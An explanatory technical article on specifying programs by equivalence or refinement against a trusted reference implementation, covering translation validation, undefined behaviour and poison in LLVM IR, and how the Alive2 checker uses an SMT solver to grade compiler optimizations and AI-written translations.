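# Equivalence with a trusted reference implementation as a program specification

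## Using a trusted program as the specification

A program specification is a statement of what a program must do, precise enough that someone can judge a finished program against it. Most specifications are written in prose, which leaves gaps. A formal specification is written in logic, usually as a precondition, which describes the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which describes how the output must relate to the input. Another exact way to specify a program is to require it to behave the same as an existing program that people already trust. The trusted program is then the reference, and the program being judged is the candidate.

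Compiler researchers have used trusted programs as specifications since the late 1990s. The method matters more now that language models write large amounts of code that somebody has to grade. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the distance between an informal request and a program's precise behavior the "intent gap" and argues that AI-generated code widens it to an unprecedented scale. A grader who has a trusted reference can set intent aside for the moment and check whether two programs do the same thing, which a machine can at least attempt.

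### Why logical specifications are scarce

Writing requirements in logic is slow even for small programs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, wrote formal specifications for all 164 problems in HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises used to test code-writing models. This took people with years of theorem-proving experience several person-weeks. For production software, the specification also has to be maintained. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, says the effort of writing and maintaining a model is why everyday software is seldom formally verified.

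Language models could write the specifications instead, but the evidence on how well they do it is mixed. Yang and colleagues gave six models the description and code of each HumanEval problem and asked for a specification. A specification passed if a prover could show that it admitted every known correct input-output pair, about 756 per problem, and could not show that it admitted any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the problems and the weakest on 1%. Those figures understate the models' skill because the prover, also a language model, could confirm all the correct pairs for only 30% of the specifications that human experts had written.

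*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models wrote specifications for programs known to be correct. A verifier confirmed 23% of the specifications when the models saw only the code, 18% when they saw the code and the written requirement, and 9% when they saw the requirement and the function's signature. In one case, a model that saw only the code wrote a specification that mirrored the code's formula. Such a specification is close to a reference program in a different notation.

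*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports better results. Of 110 model-written specifications, 106 were logically equivalent to an expert's, with test cases used to catch wrong specifications and trigger another attempt. The effort of writing specifications for textbook-sized functions may therefore fall quickly.

Larger software has a different problem, which making specifications easier to write does not solve. Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that outside a few domains, such as compilers and cryptographic libraries, there is no coherent specification to write down. The PDF format has a well-maintained standard and many implementations, yet every PDF reader repairs malformed files in its own way, and for most files in a large collection nobody can say whether they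 are good or bad. Galois spent several years on a formal PDF specification, which matched neither the behavior of real readers nor any agreed idea of correct behavior.

Teams have many partial specifications instead of a complete one. Galois lists slide decks, tests, reference implementations and the system itself, since any change in a legacy system's behavior may count as a violation. The review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), which covers 83 studies of how language models help decide whether a program's output is correct, also notes that everyday software rarely has a written specification. It adds that a verdict based only on the model's own knowledge can be wrong without any sign of the error. A running program at least produces a definite answer when given an input.

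Ramos and Engler, in *Practical, low-effort equivalence verification of real code*, point out that a logical specification requires the user to describe all the behavior that matters before any checking can start. A reference implementation already provides that description, so the user only has to specify the cases in which the two programs may differ, and can wait to do so until the checker reports a difference that doesn't matter. Ramos and Engler estimate that this typically takes orders of magnitude less effort.

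The proof is also easier when the two programs are similar. Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014) argue in *Automating Regression Verification* that the effort of proving two versions equivalent depends mainly on the difference between them and much less on their overall size. In one of their examples, g1(n) adds up the integers from 1 to n by plain recursion, and an optimized version, g2(n, s), carries the running total in s. A full logical specification would have to contain the formula n(n+1)/2, but to prove that the versions agree, one only has to show that g1(n) + s = g2(n, s) at every step and then set s to 0. Their tool inferred a relation of this kind in about three seconds, without determining what the functions compute.

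### The criterion and its three choices

The basic requirement fits on one line:

**for every input x in the domain D: obs(candidate(x)) = obs(reference(x))**

Here obs picks out the part of a program's run to compare, which is its observable behavior. If the condition holds, the two programs are equivalent. The verdict is meaningful only after whoever sets up the check has chosen the domain D, the observation obs, and the relation between the two sides, which is equality in this basic form.

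The domain matters because a reference also does something on inputs that nobody cares about. The C library function isdigit reports whether a character is a digit, and the C standard defines its result only for a limited range of integers, so two libraries may treat 1000 differently and both be correct. Ramos and Engler wrap both versions in a few lines of C that skip any value outside the range. Without this restriction, the comparison could reject a correct candidate, but a domain that is too narrow can leave bugs undetected.

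The same wrapper also converts every nonzero result to 1 before the comparison, because the standard requires only that isdigit return some nonzero number for a digit. With both adjustments, no mismatches remained for isdigit or 11 similar routines.

Whole programs offer more to observe, and researchers have made different choices. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* presents CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Leroy observes whether the program terminates, runs forever or performs an undefined operation, along with its sequence of input and output operations. In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, Necula (2000) observes function calls and returns, including the state of memory at each. He notes that requiring the same sequence of memory operations forbids legitimate optimizations, while requiring only that a memory-safe program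 stay memory-safe lets subtle errors through. Ramos and Engler compare all the memory that a caller can reach from the function's result and arguments. They let addresses differ as long as the objects at those addresses match, and they ignore global variables that the caller cannot reach in this way, since independent implementations tend to keep incompatible sets of them.

Equality is often too strict a relation between the candidate and the reference, as Leroy explains, because a language may allow a program more than one behavior. C, for example, leaves open the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression. A compiler picks one order, so the compiled program has fewer possible behaviors than its source. The suitable relation is then refinement, which requires that the reference allow every behavior of the candidate. Refinement also handles undefined behavior, meaning operations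 after which the language permits anything. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* that their version of refinement reduces to equivalence when a program has no undefined behavior. Felsing and colleagues also allow relations in which the outputs must differ in a stated way. If a new version of a billing function returns cents where the old one returned dollars, the new result must equal 100 times the old.

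### A sorting routine, specified both ways

Suppose a language model has written a fast routine for sorting lists of integers. The reference can be a simple program that repeatedly moves the smallest remaining element of the input to the end of the output until the input is empty. This program is slow on long lists, but a reader can check it by eye. The domain is all finite lists of integers, the observation is the returned list, and the relation is equality. The observation excludes running time because the new routine is meant to be faster than the reference.

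A property-style specification of the same task requires the output to be in ascending order and to be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same elements the same number of times. Both requirements are necessary, because a routine that always returns the empty list satisfies the first, and one that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second. Together they accept exactly the programs that the reference comparison accepts, because a list of integers has only one ascending permutation.

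The two specifications can disagree once ties are visible. Suppose the list holds records to be sorted by score: Ann with 2, Bo with 1, and Cy with 2. If the slow reference always takes the first of several equal records, it returns Bo, Ann, Cy. A candidate that returns Bo, Cy, Ann has also produced an ordered permutation, so it meets the property specification but fails the comparison. That failure is appropriate only if someone wanted tied records to keep their original order. If nobody did, comparing just the sequence of scores and the collection of records, regardless of order, makes the two specifications agree again.

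Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, encounters the same problem with search trees, since two trees of different shapes can hold the same information. He compares their sorted contents instead of their shapes.

Logical specifications have the advantage here because they can leave open what the task leaves open, whereas a reference always gives one answer. But it is easy to leave too much out of a logical specification. Yang and colleagues use a HumanEval problem that asks for only the elements at every third position to be sorted. Their specification needs a third clause to keep all the other elements in place, and without it the specification would accept wrong programs. A reference takes out every third element, sorts those and puts them back, so it needs no separate clause for the others.

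Hughes tested how much this completeness helps in finding bugs. He planted eight bugs in an implementation of search trees and ran random tests against several kinds of property. Properties that compared each operation with the same operation on a simple sorted list, which he describes as a kind of reference implementation, needed 5.8 tests on average to expose a bug. Properties relating the results of two calls needed 56, and postconditions needed 77. These averages leave out one of the eight bugs and come from a single data structure with planted bugs, so the ratio may not hold for other code. Hughes also warns against references that merely replicate the code under test, because they take as much work to write as the original and probably repeat its misconceptions. A reference has to be simpler than the candidate or trusted for another reason, such as years of use.

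### What graders use it for

Much AI coding work comes with a reference program. When a model translates a C program into Rust, the reference is the C program. When it optimizes or refactors code, the reference is the version before the change. When it decompiles a program, recovering readable source code from the compiled version, the reference is the compiled program. In all of these tasks, the model can read the reference, which contains every behavior it has to reproduce, so a mismatch inside the agreed domain is hard to excuse.

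In other tasks, the model receives only a description, such as a question to answer from a database or a circuit to design, and the grader compares its work with a hidden reference program (called the "gold" query or "golden" design). Here the reference is only one of several possible right answers. For example, an instruction to sort the records by score doesn't mention that the hidden reference keeps tied records in their original order. A model that returns Bo, Cy, Ann has followed the instruction but still fails. A mismatch is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than in translation, and the domain and the observation need more care, since they should cover only what the description specifies. In both sorts of task, as Ramos and Engler remark of their own tool, the comparison cannot reveal an error that both programs share.

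### Origin: translation validation

*Translation Validation*, a 1998 paper by Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, named the idea of checking a program against the program it came from. At the time, the ambitious way to make a compiler trustworthy was to prove that it translates every program correctly. Such proofs are very hard, and each revision of the compiler requires a new one, which tends to freeze the compiler's design. The paper proposed leaving the compiler unproved and checking the output of each run against its input.

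Their test case was a translator from SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to their surroundings, into C. A SIGNAL variable has a value only at certain instants, while a C variable always holds one. The researchers therefore compared the two programs at one chosen point in the generated C loop, and counted a variable as present there only if a flag in the C code marked it so. They then checked whether the C code refined the SIGNAL program. If the check succeeded, the analyzer produced a proof script for a second, much simpler program to recheck. If it failed, the analyzer produced a counterexample, a scenario in which the generated code behaves differently from its source.

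Two years later Necula applied the method to the GNU C compiler, which was in everyday use. His validator compared the program before and after each optimization pass, with no help from the compiler. He tested it while compiling large programs such as the Linux kernel and the compiler itself. The validator isolated a known compiler bug, but it made compilation four times slower, and for some optimizations it raised a false alarm in about 10% of the functions.

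Pnueli and colleagues stress that the check does not depend on how the translator produced its output. A technique built for compilers can therefore grade code from a language model. Leroy explains that an unverified compiler combined with a validator is as trustworthy as a verified compiler, provided that the validator has a correctness proof and every output it does not approve is discarded. This argument does not require the unverified component to be a compiler. In practice, the technique is harder to apply to a language model. Necula could rely on each compiler pass changing the program in a limited way and on heuristics for recognizing the change, but a language model may restructure the whole program at once.

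### The tools that do the checking

The simplest check, differential testing, runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results. Checking equivalence on untested inputs requires analyzing the programs themselves.

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that takes a logical formula over numbers, bit patterns or arrays and determines whether any values make it true. To compare a candidate program with a reference, a checker translates both into formulas and uses the solver to search for an input x on which their observable behavior differs. For example, suppose the candidate computes 2x and then divides by 2, while the reference returns x, both on unsigned 8-bit numbers. The solver can return x = 128 as a counterexample, because twice 128 is 256, which wraps around to 0 in eight bits. If the domain is restricted to numbers below 128, the solver finds that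 no such x exists, which proves the two programs equivalent on that domain without running either. If the solver runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of concrete values. At each branch that could go either way, the tool follows both and records the condition that leads down each path. Ramos and Engler illustrate it with two small C functions, one that adds an argument v to a stored number and one that mistakenly adds 1. Their tool treats v and the pointer to the stored number as unknowns. On the path where the pointer is null, both functions crash, which counts as agreement. On the other path, the results are "old value plus v" and "old value plus 1". The tool passes these to a constraint solver, which finds that they differ whenever v is not 1 and supplies a concrete failing input. On two widely used C libraries, the tool explored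 every path in 150 pairs of routines for inputs of up to 8 bytes. The guarantee covers only the paths explored, and loops can create more paths than the tool can follow.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), does little of the search for a proof itself. A person states a theorem, for example that two functions return the same result for every input, and writes a proof. The kernel, a small trusted core of the software, then checks every step. Such a proof can cover numbers of any width and loops of any length. Writing the proof is laborious, and Liao and colleagues note that it often takes ten times as much code as the program it is about. They have a language model write the difficult parts, and nobody has to trust the model because the kernel checks the finished proof.

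## Refinement: what must match when the reference has undefined behavior

Strict equality makes sense only if both programs have a definite result on every input, and many C programs don't. The C standard leaves signed addition undefined when the sum is too large for its type. If a C reference computes x + 1 on a 32-bit signed integer, the candidate has no correct result to match when x = 2147483647.

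Compilers depend on this freedom. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr follow one addition through compilation. C defines the sum of two integers only within a range that may be as narrow as −32767 to 32767. The compiler's internal language typically widens the range to that of a 32-bit integer. In machine code every addition has a result, because a sum that is too large wraps around to the negative end of the range. Each stage defines cases that the previous one left undefined, so a test for strict equality would reject a correct compiler. Making defined cases undefined would be a bug, because a program that relied on wraparound would lose it. In *Alive2*, which presents a checker for compiler optimizations, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) say that a tool without support for undefined behavior would raise too many false alarms to be practical.

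### Undefined behavior in LLVM IR

LLVM IR is the intermediate language of the LLVM compiler framework. The C compiler Clang and the Rust compiler both translate programs into LLVM IR, which LLVM optimizes before producing machine code. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, compile a C program and its Rust translation to LLVM IR and compare them there, because no formal semantics describes C and Rust in the same terms.

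LLVM IR has undefined behavior by design. Programming languages and processors differ in how they handle corner cases such as overflow, and fixing one behavior in the IR would slow down code for those that use another. Undefined behavior also lets a compiler record facts it has inferred about a program, even one written in a safe language. *A Validated Semantics for LLVM IR* (Lee, 2021) gives the example of Swift, which must stop a program when an integer overflows. Where the Swift compiler can tell that an addition will never overflow, it removes the check and marks overflow there as undefined. About one in eight additions in Swift's benchmark suite is marked this way.

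Immediate undefined behavior covers operations that make most processors halt with an error, such as dividing by zero or reading through a null pointer. Once a run reaches such an operation, LLVM IR guarantees nothing about the run, including the part before the error. LLVM's manual on undefined behavior calls this "time travel". If a function prints a line and is then certain to reach immediate undefined behavior, the optimizer may delete the print statement.

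Deferred undefined behavior is milder because the operation produces a special value, which does no harm if the program never depends on it. Lee shows why compilers need this with a loop that stores x + 1 in n array elements. To avoid repeating the addition, an optimizer can compute x + 1 once, before the loop starts. When n is 0, the original program never performs the addition, but the optimized one does. If overflow were immediate undefined behavior, the optimization would break a harmless program whenever x was the largest integer and n was 0. With deferred undefined behavior, the addition produces a bad value that the program never uses.

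LLVM IR has two such values:

- **Poison** marks the result of an invalid computation. Most operations on poison give poison again, and branching on it or dividing by it is immediate undefined behavior.
- **Undef** stands for any value of its type, and can be a different value each time the program uses it. If x is undef, x + x can be odd. Undef now comes mostly from reading memory that the program never initialized.

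The freeze instruction converts either one into an arbitrary ordinary value that stays the same at every use.

### The definition

Liao and colleagues define refinement by three cases, leaving out undef. The candidate refines the reference if the following holds for every input:

1. If the reference triggers immediate undefined behavior, the candidate may do anything.
2. If the reference returns poison, the candidate may return poison or any other value, but must not trigger immediate undefined behavior.
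3. If the reference returns an ordinary value, the candidate must return the same value and must not trigger immediate undefined behavior.

The candidate must therefore be at least as definite as the reference. Undef ranks between poison and an ordinary value, so a compiler may replace poison with undef but not the reverse. Lopes and colleagues apply the same ordering to the state of memory after a function returns.

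A more general definition collects everything a program might do on an input x into a set, Beh:

**for every input x in the domain D: Beh(candidate, x) ⊆ Beh(reference, x)**

Kim and colleagues describe each program by a set of traces, where a trace records the program's interactions with its environment and then the value it returns. If a program can behave in several ways, its set contains the traces of all of them. Undefined behavior adds every possible trace, so the inclusion holds automatically when the reference is undefined from the start, as in case 1. Case 2 follows if the set for a program that returns poison contains poison and every ordinary return value.

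When neither program has undefined behavior and both are deterministic, each program's set of possible behaviors on a given input has a single element. One set can then contain the other only if they are equal, so refinement reduces to equality.

### One replacement in both directions

Suppose the reference returns x + 1 > x for a 32-bit signed integer x, and the candidate returns true. In LLVM IR, the addition has the flag nsw ("no signed wrap"), which makes the sum poison if it overflows. A comparison with poison is also poison. For every ordinary x below 2147483647, both programs return true. When x is 2147483647, the reference returns poison, so by case 2 the candidate may return true. The replacement is therefore correct, and C compilers may make it.

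Now suppose the reference returns true and the candidate computes x + 1 > x. At x = 2147483647, the reference returns an ordinary value and the candidate returns poison. This violates case 3, so the replacement is wrong.

Without the nsw flag the addition wraps around, and even the first replacement fails.

| Reference | Candidate | Results at x = 2147483647 | Does the candidate refine the reference? |
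|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 > x, overflow gives poison | true | poison; true | yes |
| true | x + 1 > x, overflow gives poison | true; poison | no |
| x + 1 > x, overflow wraps | true | false; true | no |

Lee uses a slightly more general comparison, a + b > a, to explain why undef alone isn't enough for compilers. If overflow produced undef, the sum would still be some 32-bit integer. When a is 2147483647, no 32-bit integer is greater than a, so the reference would return false and the optimizer could not replace the comparison with true.

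### Nondeterminism

The set definition also covers nondeterministic programs, such as Lee's example of two threads that print 1 and 2 in either order. A compiler may pick one of the allowed orders, as it does when ordering the evaluation of parts of a C expression, but it may not add a new one. If the reference always prints 1 first, a candidate that sometimes prints 2 first is wrong. In general, for every output the candidate can produce, the reference must be able to produce the same output or a less definite one.

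Undef introduces choices of this kind into plain arithmetic. For every ordinary integer x, adding x + x gives the same result as shifting the bits of x one place to the left. If x is undef, each use of it can take a different value. The shift uses x once and always gives an even number, while the addition uses it twice and can give any number. The even numbers are a subset of all numbers, so a compiler may replace the addition with the shift but not the reverse. *Alive2 Part 3* points out that a function with a one-bit argument has four possible inputs: 0, 1, undef and poison.

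### Restricted inputs

Undefined behavior can also express a restriction on the input domain. The LLVM IR instruction llvm.assume triggers immediate undefined behavior if its condition is false. Adding "assume y is not 0" to the start of the reference lets the candidate do anything when y = 0. Liao and colleagues write optimization preconditions this way. The restriction has to be in the reference, because putting it only in the candidate would make the candidate undefined on inputs where the reference is defined.

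Other checkers put the restriction in the definition of correctness. *Heimdall* (2026) presents a tool that translates eBPF programs, which run inside an operating system's kernel, from C to Rust. The tool requires the two versions to agree only on inputs that satisfy a safety condition, under which every call to a kernel helper function succeeds. For uninitialized memory, it instead assumes that every read gives zero. C leaves the result of such a read open, so this assumption gives the reference a definite result that the candidate must match.

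### Candidates that panic

Rust programs often panic (stop with an error) where a C program would continue. Whether a panic is acceptable depends on how C defines the behavior for the same input. If a signed addition overflows in the C reference, the C standard allows any behavior, so a Rust candidate may panic. Unsigned arithmetic in C is defined to wrap around, so a panic there violates refinement. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) reports a translated multiplication that panics on inputs where the unsigned C version wraps.

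According to *RustyDL* (2026), an overflowing addition panics in Rust's debug mode and wraps in release mode. The same Rust source can therefore match an unsigned C addition in release mode but not in debug mode.

The choice of library function can also cause panics. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* (2026) examines a tool that replaces C operations with their closest safe Rust equivalents. For example, the tool replaces strcpy, which copies text, with copy_from_slice, which panics on some inputs that the original C accepts.

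Comparing the programs in LLVM IR can cause false alarms. Signed overflow is undefined behavior in C, but in LLVM IR it only produces poison, and a function that returns poison still returns. Lopes and colleagues require the candidate to return whenever the reference does, unless the reference has triggered immediate undefined behavior. A Rust function that panics on overflow can therefore fail the check against the compiled C, even though the C standard permits the panic.

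### What refinement gives up

Refinement allows the candidate to do anything on inputs for which the reference has undefined behavior. Lopes and Regehr give a harmless example. The reference divides x by y, and the candidate does the same except that it returns 8888 when y is 0. The candidate passes because division by zero is undefined in the reference, and for the same reason it would pass if it deleted a file when y was 0.

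A more realistic danger is a login routine in C that counts failed attempts in a signed 32-bit integer and never checks for overflow. Suppose a translation behaves identently until the counter overflows and then lets the user in. The translation refines the C program, and the proof would be valid whether the translator added the behavior by accident or on purpose. The original, compiled in the usual way, might have wrapped the counter and refused the login.

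The candidate's freedom depends on the definition. With time travel, the candidate need not reproduce output that came before the undefined operation. Under Kim and colleagues' trace definition, it must still print whatever the reference printed before the error, and only what follows is left open. If the reference is undefined from the start on every input, both definitions accept any candidate. LLVM's manual therefore warns developers against writing tests that divide by poison, because checking them cannot show whether an optimization is correct.

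A grader can look for these gaps by also running the check in the opposite direction, which Alive2 offers as an option. In the division example, the reverse check fails with the counterexample y = 0, where the candidate is more definite than the reference. Someone can then judge whether the extra behavior is acceptable. The alternative is to define the reference's behavior for every input.

*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden et al., 2026) takes that second approach for a US defense research program on translating C to Rust. Its reference is the C program as LLVM compiles it on the test machine. The Rust version must match any output the compiled program gives reliably, even if the C standard calls the operation undefined. This protects users who depend on what the old program does, and many C programs rely on overflow wrapping around. It also requires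 a translator to preserve behavior that may be a security flaw, even though removing such flaws is often the reason for moving to Rust. The benchmark's automated scoring currently skips test inputs known to trigger undefined behavior. Okhravi and colleagues consider a silent change of behavior the worst outcome, but they say the best way to handle undefined behavior is unclear.

Refinement is adequate for grading AI-written translations on inputs where the reference has defined behavior. On other inputs, the grader needs a separate rule, such as requiring the candidate either to panic or to match the compiled C program.

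### Removing undef from LLVM

Undef causes trouble even in programs that never mention it, because a checker must usually assume that any input could be undef. *Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR* (Lobo, McIver and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alive2 finds 136 incorrect optimizations in LLVM's test suite, 25 of which are incorrect only because undef exists.

LLVM's developers eliminated 58% of the uses of undef in its code over five years, mostly by substituting poison or freeze. Most of the remaining uses come from reading uninitialized memory, where poison cannot simply replace undef. C lets several small fields of a structure share one word of memory, and to set a field, the compiled program loads the whole word, changes a few bits and stores it back. On the first write, the word is still uninitialized. If its bits were poison, loading them would make the whole word poison, and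 the field's new value would be lost.

Lobo and colleagues solve this with a "freezing load", which replaces only the poison bits with arbitrary fixed ones. They also add a type for raw memory contents, so that a program can copy partly initialized data without spreading the poison. Across 20 benchmark programs, making uninitialized memory poison had no effect on average running time, and the new type slowed programs by 0.8% on average. LLVM has merged the first patch that introduces the type.

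Removing undef would also make refinement easier to check. Each use of undef is a separate free choice, so the solver has to show that for every choice open to the candidate there exists a matching choice for the reference. Questions that alternate "for every" and "there exists" are hard for solvers. Poison needs only a yes-or-no flag on each value, because anything may replace it. The freeze instruction still introduces a choice, but every later use shares it. Kim and colleagues already remove undef from the compiled programs before their proofs begin.

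## Bounded equivalence checking with a solver: how Alive2 works

Alive2 is an open-source checker that Lopes and colleagues built for LLVM's optimizer. It takes two functions in LLVM IR and checks whether one refines the other. A grader can compile a reference and an AI-written candidate to LLVM IR, then give both to Alive2.

To run without human help, Alive2 checks only executions up to a fixed size.

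### From two functions to a formula

Alive2 first translates both functions into its own representation. It uses LLVM's parser for this but none of LLVM's analyses, because they are part of the software being checked and may have bugs.

Alive2 next removes loops, because a solver works on a formula of fixed length and a loop may run any number of times. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. A run that would need more copies jumps to an artificial dead end, called a sink, and Alive2 adds a condition that excludes such runs. Otherwise, it might compare a finished run of one function with an unfinished run of the other and report a difference that doesn't exist.

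Alive2 then turns each function into expressions over its inputs. It represents every variable as a pair of a value and a poison flag. Where two branches rejoin, Alive2 merges their results into one if-then-else expression, whereas symbolic execution follows each path separately. For example, a function that computes an absolute value becomes "if x < 0 then −x, else x". The final state of a function includes its return value, its memory and a flag for immediate undefined behavior.

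Finally, Alive2 sends a series of questions to the SMT solver Z3:

1. Are the conditions on the inputs impossible to satisfy? If so, every candidate would pass, and the check would be worthless.
2. Can the candidate trigger immediate undefined behavior on an input where the reference doesn't?
3. Can one function return where the other doesn't?
4. Can the candidate return poison where the reference doesn't?
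5. Can the candidate return undef where the reference returns an ordinary value?
6. Can the two functions return different ordinary values?
7. Can the candidate leave memory in a state that the reference doesn't allow?

Splitting the check up in this way makes each question easier for Z3 and shows the user which part of refinement failed.

### One query in 8-bit arithmetic

A signed 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127. In the following pair, the reference (src, for "source") doubles x and then halves the result, and the candidate (tgt, for "target") returns x unchanged.

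```
define i8 @src(i8 %x) {
  %m = mul i8 %x, 2
  %r = sdiv i8 %m, 2
  ret i8 %r
}

define i8 @tgt(i8 %x) {
  ret i8 %x
}
```

As written, the multiplication wraps around. Neither function can trigger immediate undefined behavior or touch memory, and if x is poison, both return poison. Leaving undef aside, only the sixth question can expose a violation:

**Is there an 8-bit x such that sdiv(mul(x, 2), 2) ≠ x?**

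One answer is x = 64. Doubling it gives 128, which wraps to −128, and half of −128 is −64. Alive2 reports such an input as a counterexample, together with the intermediate values in both functions. Any x below −64 or above 63 is a counterexample, which is half of the 256 possible inputs. As Liao and colleagues explain, Z3 converts the arithmetic into a circuit of true-or-false values and searches for input bits that satisfy it, instead of trying inputs one at a time.

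Now suppose the multiplication has the flag nsw, so that overflow produces poison. The reference then returns poison whenever x is below −64 or above 63, and the candidate may return anything there. The question becomes narrower:

**Is there an 8-bit x such that −64 ≤ x ≤ 63 and sdiv(mul(x, 2), 2) ≠ x?**

No such x exists, and Alive2 prints "Transformation seems to be correct!"

A third outcome is that Z3 runs out of time or memory, in which case Alive2 gives no verdict.

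### Programs that can choose

The queries so far only look for an input. If the reference may produce several results, the candidate has to match just one of them, and the question needs a second part. Let c stand for the free choices in the candidate and r for those in the reference:

**Are there an input x and choices c such that, for every r, candidate(x, c) fails to refine reference(x, r)?**

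Suppose the reference returns freeze(poison), which is an arbitrary 8-bit number, and the candidate returns 0. The candidate would fail only if every possible result of the reference differed from 0. Since 0 is one of those results, the candidate passes. If the roles are reversed, the candidate can return 5 while the reference always returns 0, so the check fails.

Alive2 treats a function's argument as either entirely undef or not undef at all, to limit the number of choices that undef creates. LLVM also permits values in which only some bits are undefined, so Alive2 can miss a bug, but Lopes and colleagues consider the risk small.

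### Memory and function calls

Alive2 models memory as separate blocks, one for each variable or allocation. A pointer consists of a block number and an offset into that block, and any access outside the block is immediate undefined behavior. Because no loops remain, Alive2 can work out in advance how many blocks the functions could access, so a few bits are enough for the block number. For each byte, the model records its value, which bits are poison, and whether the byte belongs to a pointer.

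Determining which blocks a pointer might refer to takes a lot of computation. The developers later introduced a more precise encoding that gives every block its own array and separates blocks allocated inside the function from all others. In their benchmarks, more than 96% of the pointers that programs read or wrote through could refer to only one of these two groups, so the solver has many fewer cases to check.

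Alive2's verdict depends on how it models memory allocation. The C function malloc returns a null pointer when it cannot provide memory. Some programs check for this, and others use the pointer without checking. If the model always let malloc succeed, Alive2 would accept a candidate that deletes the reference's null checks. If the model let malloc fail at any time, a reference without a null check would have undefined behavior in one of its possible runs, and Alive2 would accept almost any candidate. The later encoding therefore requires the candidate to pass under both models.

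Alive2 does not analyze the bodies of the functions that the two programs call. It assumes that an unknown function may return any value and change memory in any way, but that a call in the candidate has the same effect as the reference's call if both receive the same arguments and memory. The candidate must not make a call that has no counterpart in the reference. Library functions need special rules because LLVM replaces some of them with others. For example, it replaces a call to printf that prints fixed text with a call to the simpler puts. In 2021, Alive2 had rules for 117 of the 463 library functions that LLVM recognizes, and some of those rules were incomplete.

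### Missed bugs instead of false alarms

Compiler developers have to investigate every bug report, and they soon ignore a tool that often reports correct code as wrong. Lopes and Regehr say in *Alive2 Part 2* that they take false positives very seriously for this reason. Where Alive2 has to simplify, it is therefore designed to miss bugs rather than raise false alarms.

When Alive2 encounters an instruction it doesn't support, it usually substitutes a call to an unknown function and tags the substitution. If Z3 then finds a violation, Alive2 checks whether the counterexample depends on anything tagged. If it does, the violation may come from Alive2's model rather than from the code, so Alive2 lists the unsupported features instead of reporting a bug.

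To find out how many bugs this policy causes Alive2 to miss, Lopes and colleagues picked 36 incorrect optimizations at random from bug reports that other people had filed. Alive2 detected 29. Five of the seven misses came from an assumption that a called function never changes the caller's local variables, even if it has their addresses. The later memory encoding dropped that assumption. Of the other two misses, one involved an infinite loop and the other a loop that exits only after about 65,000 iterations. When the researchers edited the seven tests to avoid these limits, Alive2 found six of the bugs and timed out after an hour on the seventh.

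For a grader, a counterexample from Alive2 is therefore stronger evidence than a pass. A pass also calls for more caution when the code is AI-written, because the developers justify some shortcuts in the memory encoding by noting that LLVM's own analyses are no more precise and by assuming that the compiler is not malicious. A language model can make changes that no LLVM optimization would, so a shortcut that is harmless for checking a compiler may hide a mistake in the model's code.

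### Bugs found in LLVM

Lopes and colleagues first ran Alive2 on LLVM's unit tests, which include about 36,000 functions for testing optimizations. LLVM already passed these tests, but many of them only check for certain text in the output. In an example from Lopes and Regehr, a test for replacing division by a power of two with a shift might check only that the output contains a shift instruction. Alive2 ignores the expected text and compares what each function does before and after optimization.

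Alive2 reported 121 violations, 15 of which came from its own errors or from tests designed to fail. The researchers reported 47 new bugs to LLVM's developers, and the two groups had fixed 28 of them by the time the paper appeared in 2021. The later memory encoding exposed 21 more bugs, 10 of which had been fixed when it was published. In one of these bugs, an optimization copied only 32 bits of a 64-bit value.

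Another bug involved adding four numbers. The original code computed ((a + b) + c) + d, and the optimized code computed (a + c) + (b + d) so that the processor could do two additions at once. Both versions used the nsw flag. With 8-bit numbers, let a and c be 100 and let b and d be −100. The original produces 0, then 100, then 0, without overflowing. The optimized version starts with 100 + 100, which overflows and gives poison. LLVM's developers fixed the bug by removing the flag from the optimized code.

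Some violations had no obvious fix because LLVM's manual was unclear. The select instruction, which picks one of two values, could interact with poison in at least five ways, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. A formal checker needs an exact definition of the language, so the developers had to settle parts of LLVM's definition during the work on Alive2, which led to eight patches to the manual.

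Real applications proved much harder than unit tests. While compiling the database SQLite, Lopes and colleagues collected about 12,200 pairs of functions that an optimization had changed. With a limit of one minute per solver call, Alive2 reached these results:

| Result | Pairs of functions |
|---|---|
| Candidate refines reference | 2,314 |
| Violation | 38 |
| Out of time | 2,102 |
| Out of memory | 100 |
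| Unsupported feature | 7,543 |

Alive2 reached a definite verdict on about a fifth of the pairs. Across SQLite and four other programs, raising the time limit to five minutes increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. For SQLite, the time limit was a smaller obstacle than unsupported features, mainly function pointers and library functions that Alive2 does not model.

### How LLVM developers use it now

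LLVM's *InstCombine contributor guide*, which covers the part of the optimizer that makes small local rewrites, calls for at least one Alive2 proof with each proposed rewrite. The proof should be as general as possible. For example, a contributor who wants to replace x / C < x with x > 0 should not prove it only for C = 123. For an arbitrary constant C, the check fails until the contributor adds the condition that C is not 1.

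If Alive2 runs out of time, the guide also advises contributors to try narrower integers, such as 8 bits, and then to exclude undef inputs. If nothing works, they should submit the proof anyway, so a change can be accepted without a completed check.

*Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 more than 900 issues in LLVM's public tracker contained links to the online version of Alive2. Berger and colleagues extended the tool to check the machine code that LLVM generates for 64-bit ARM processors. Their program translates the machine code back into LLVM IR, and Alive2 compares the result with the original function. They found 45 previously unknown bugs this way.

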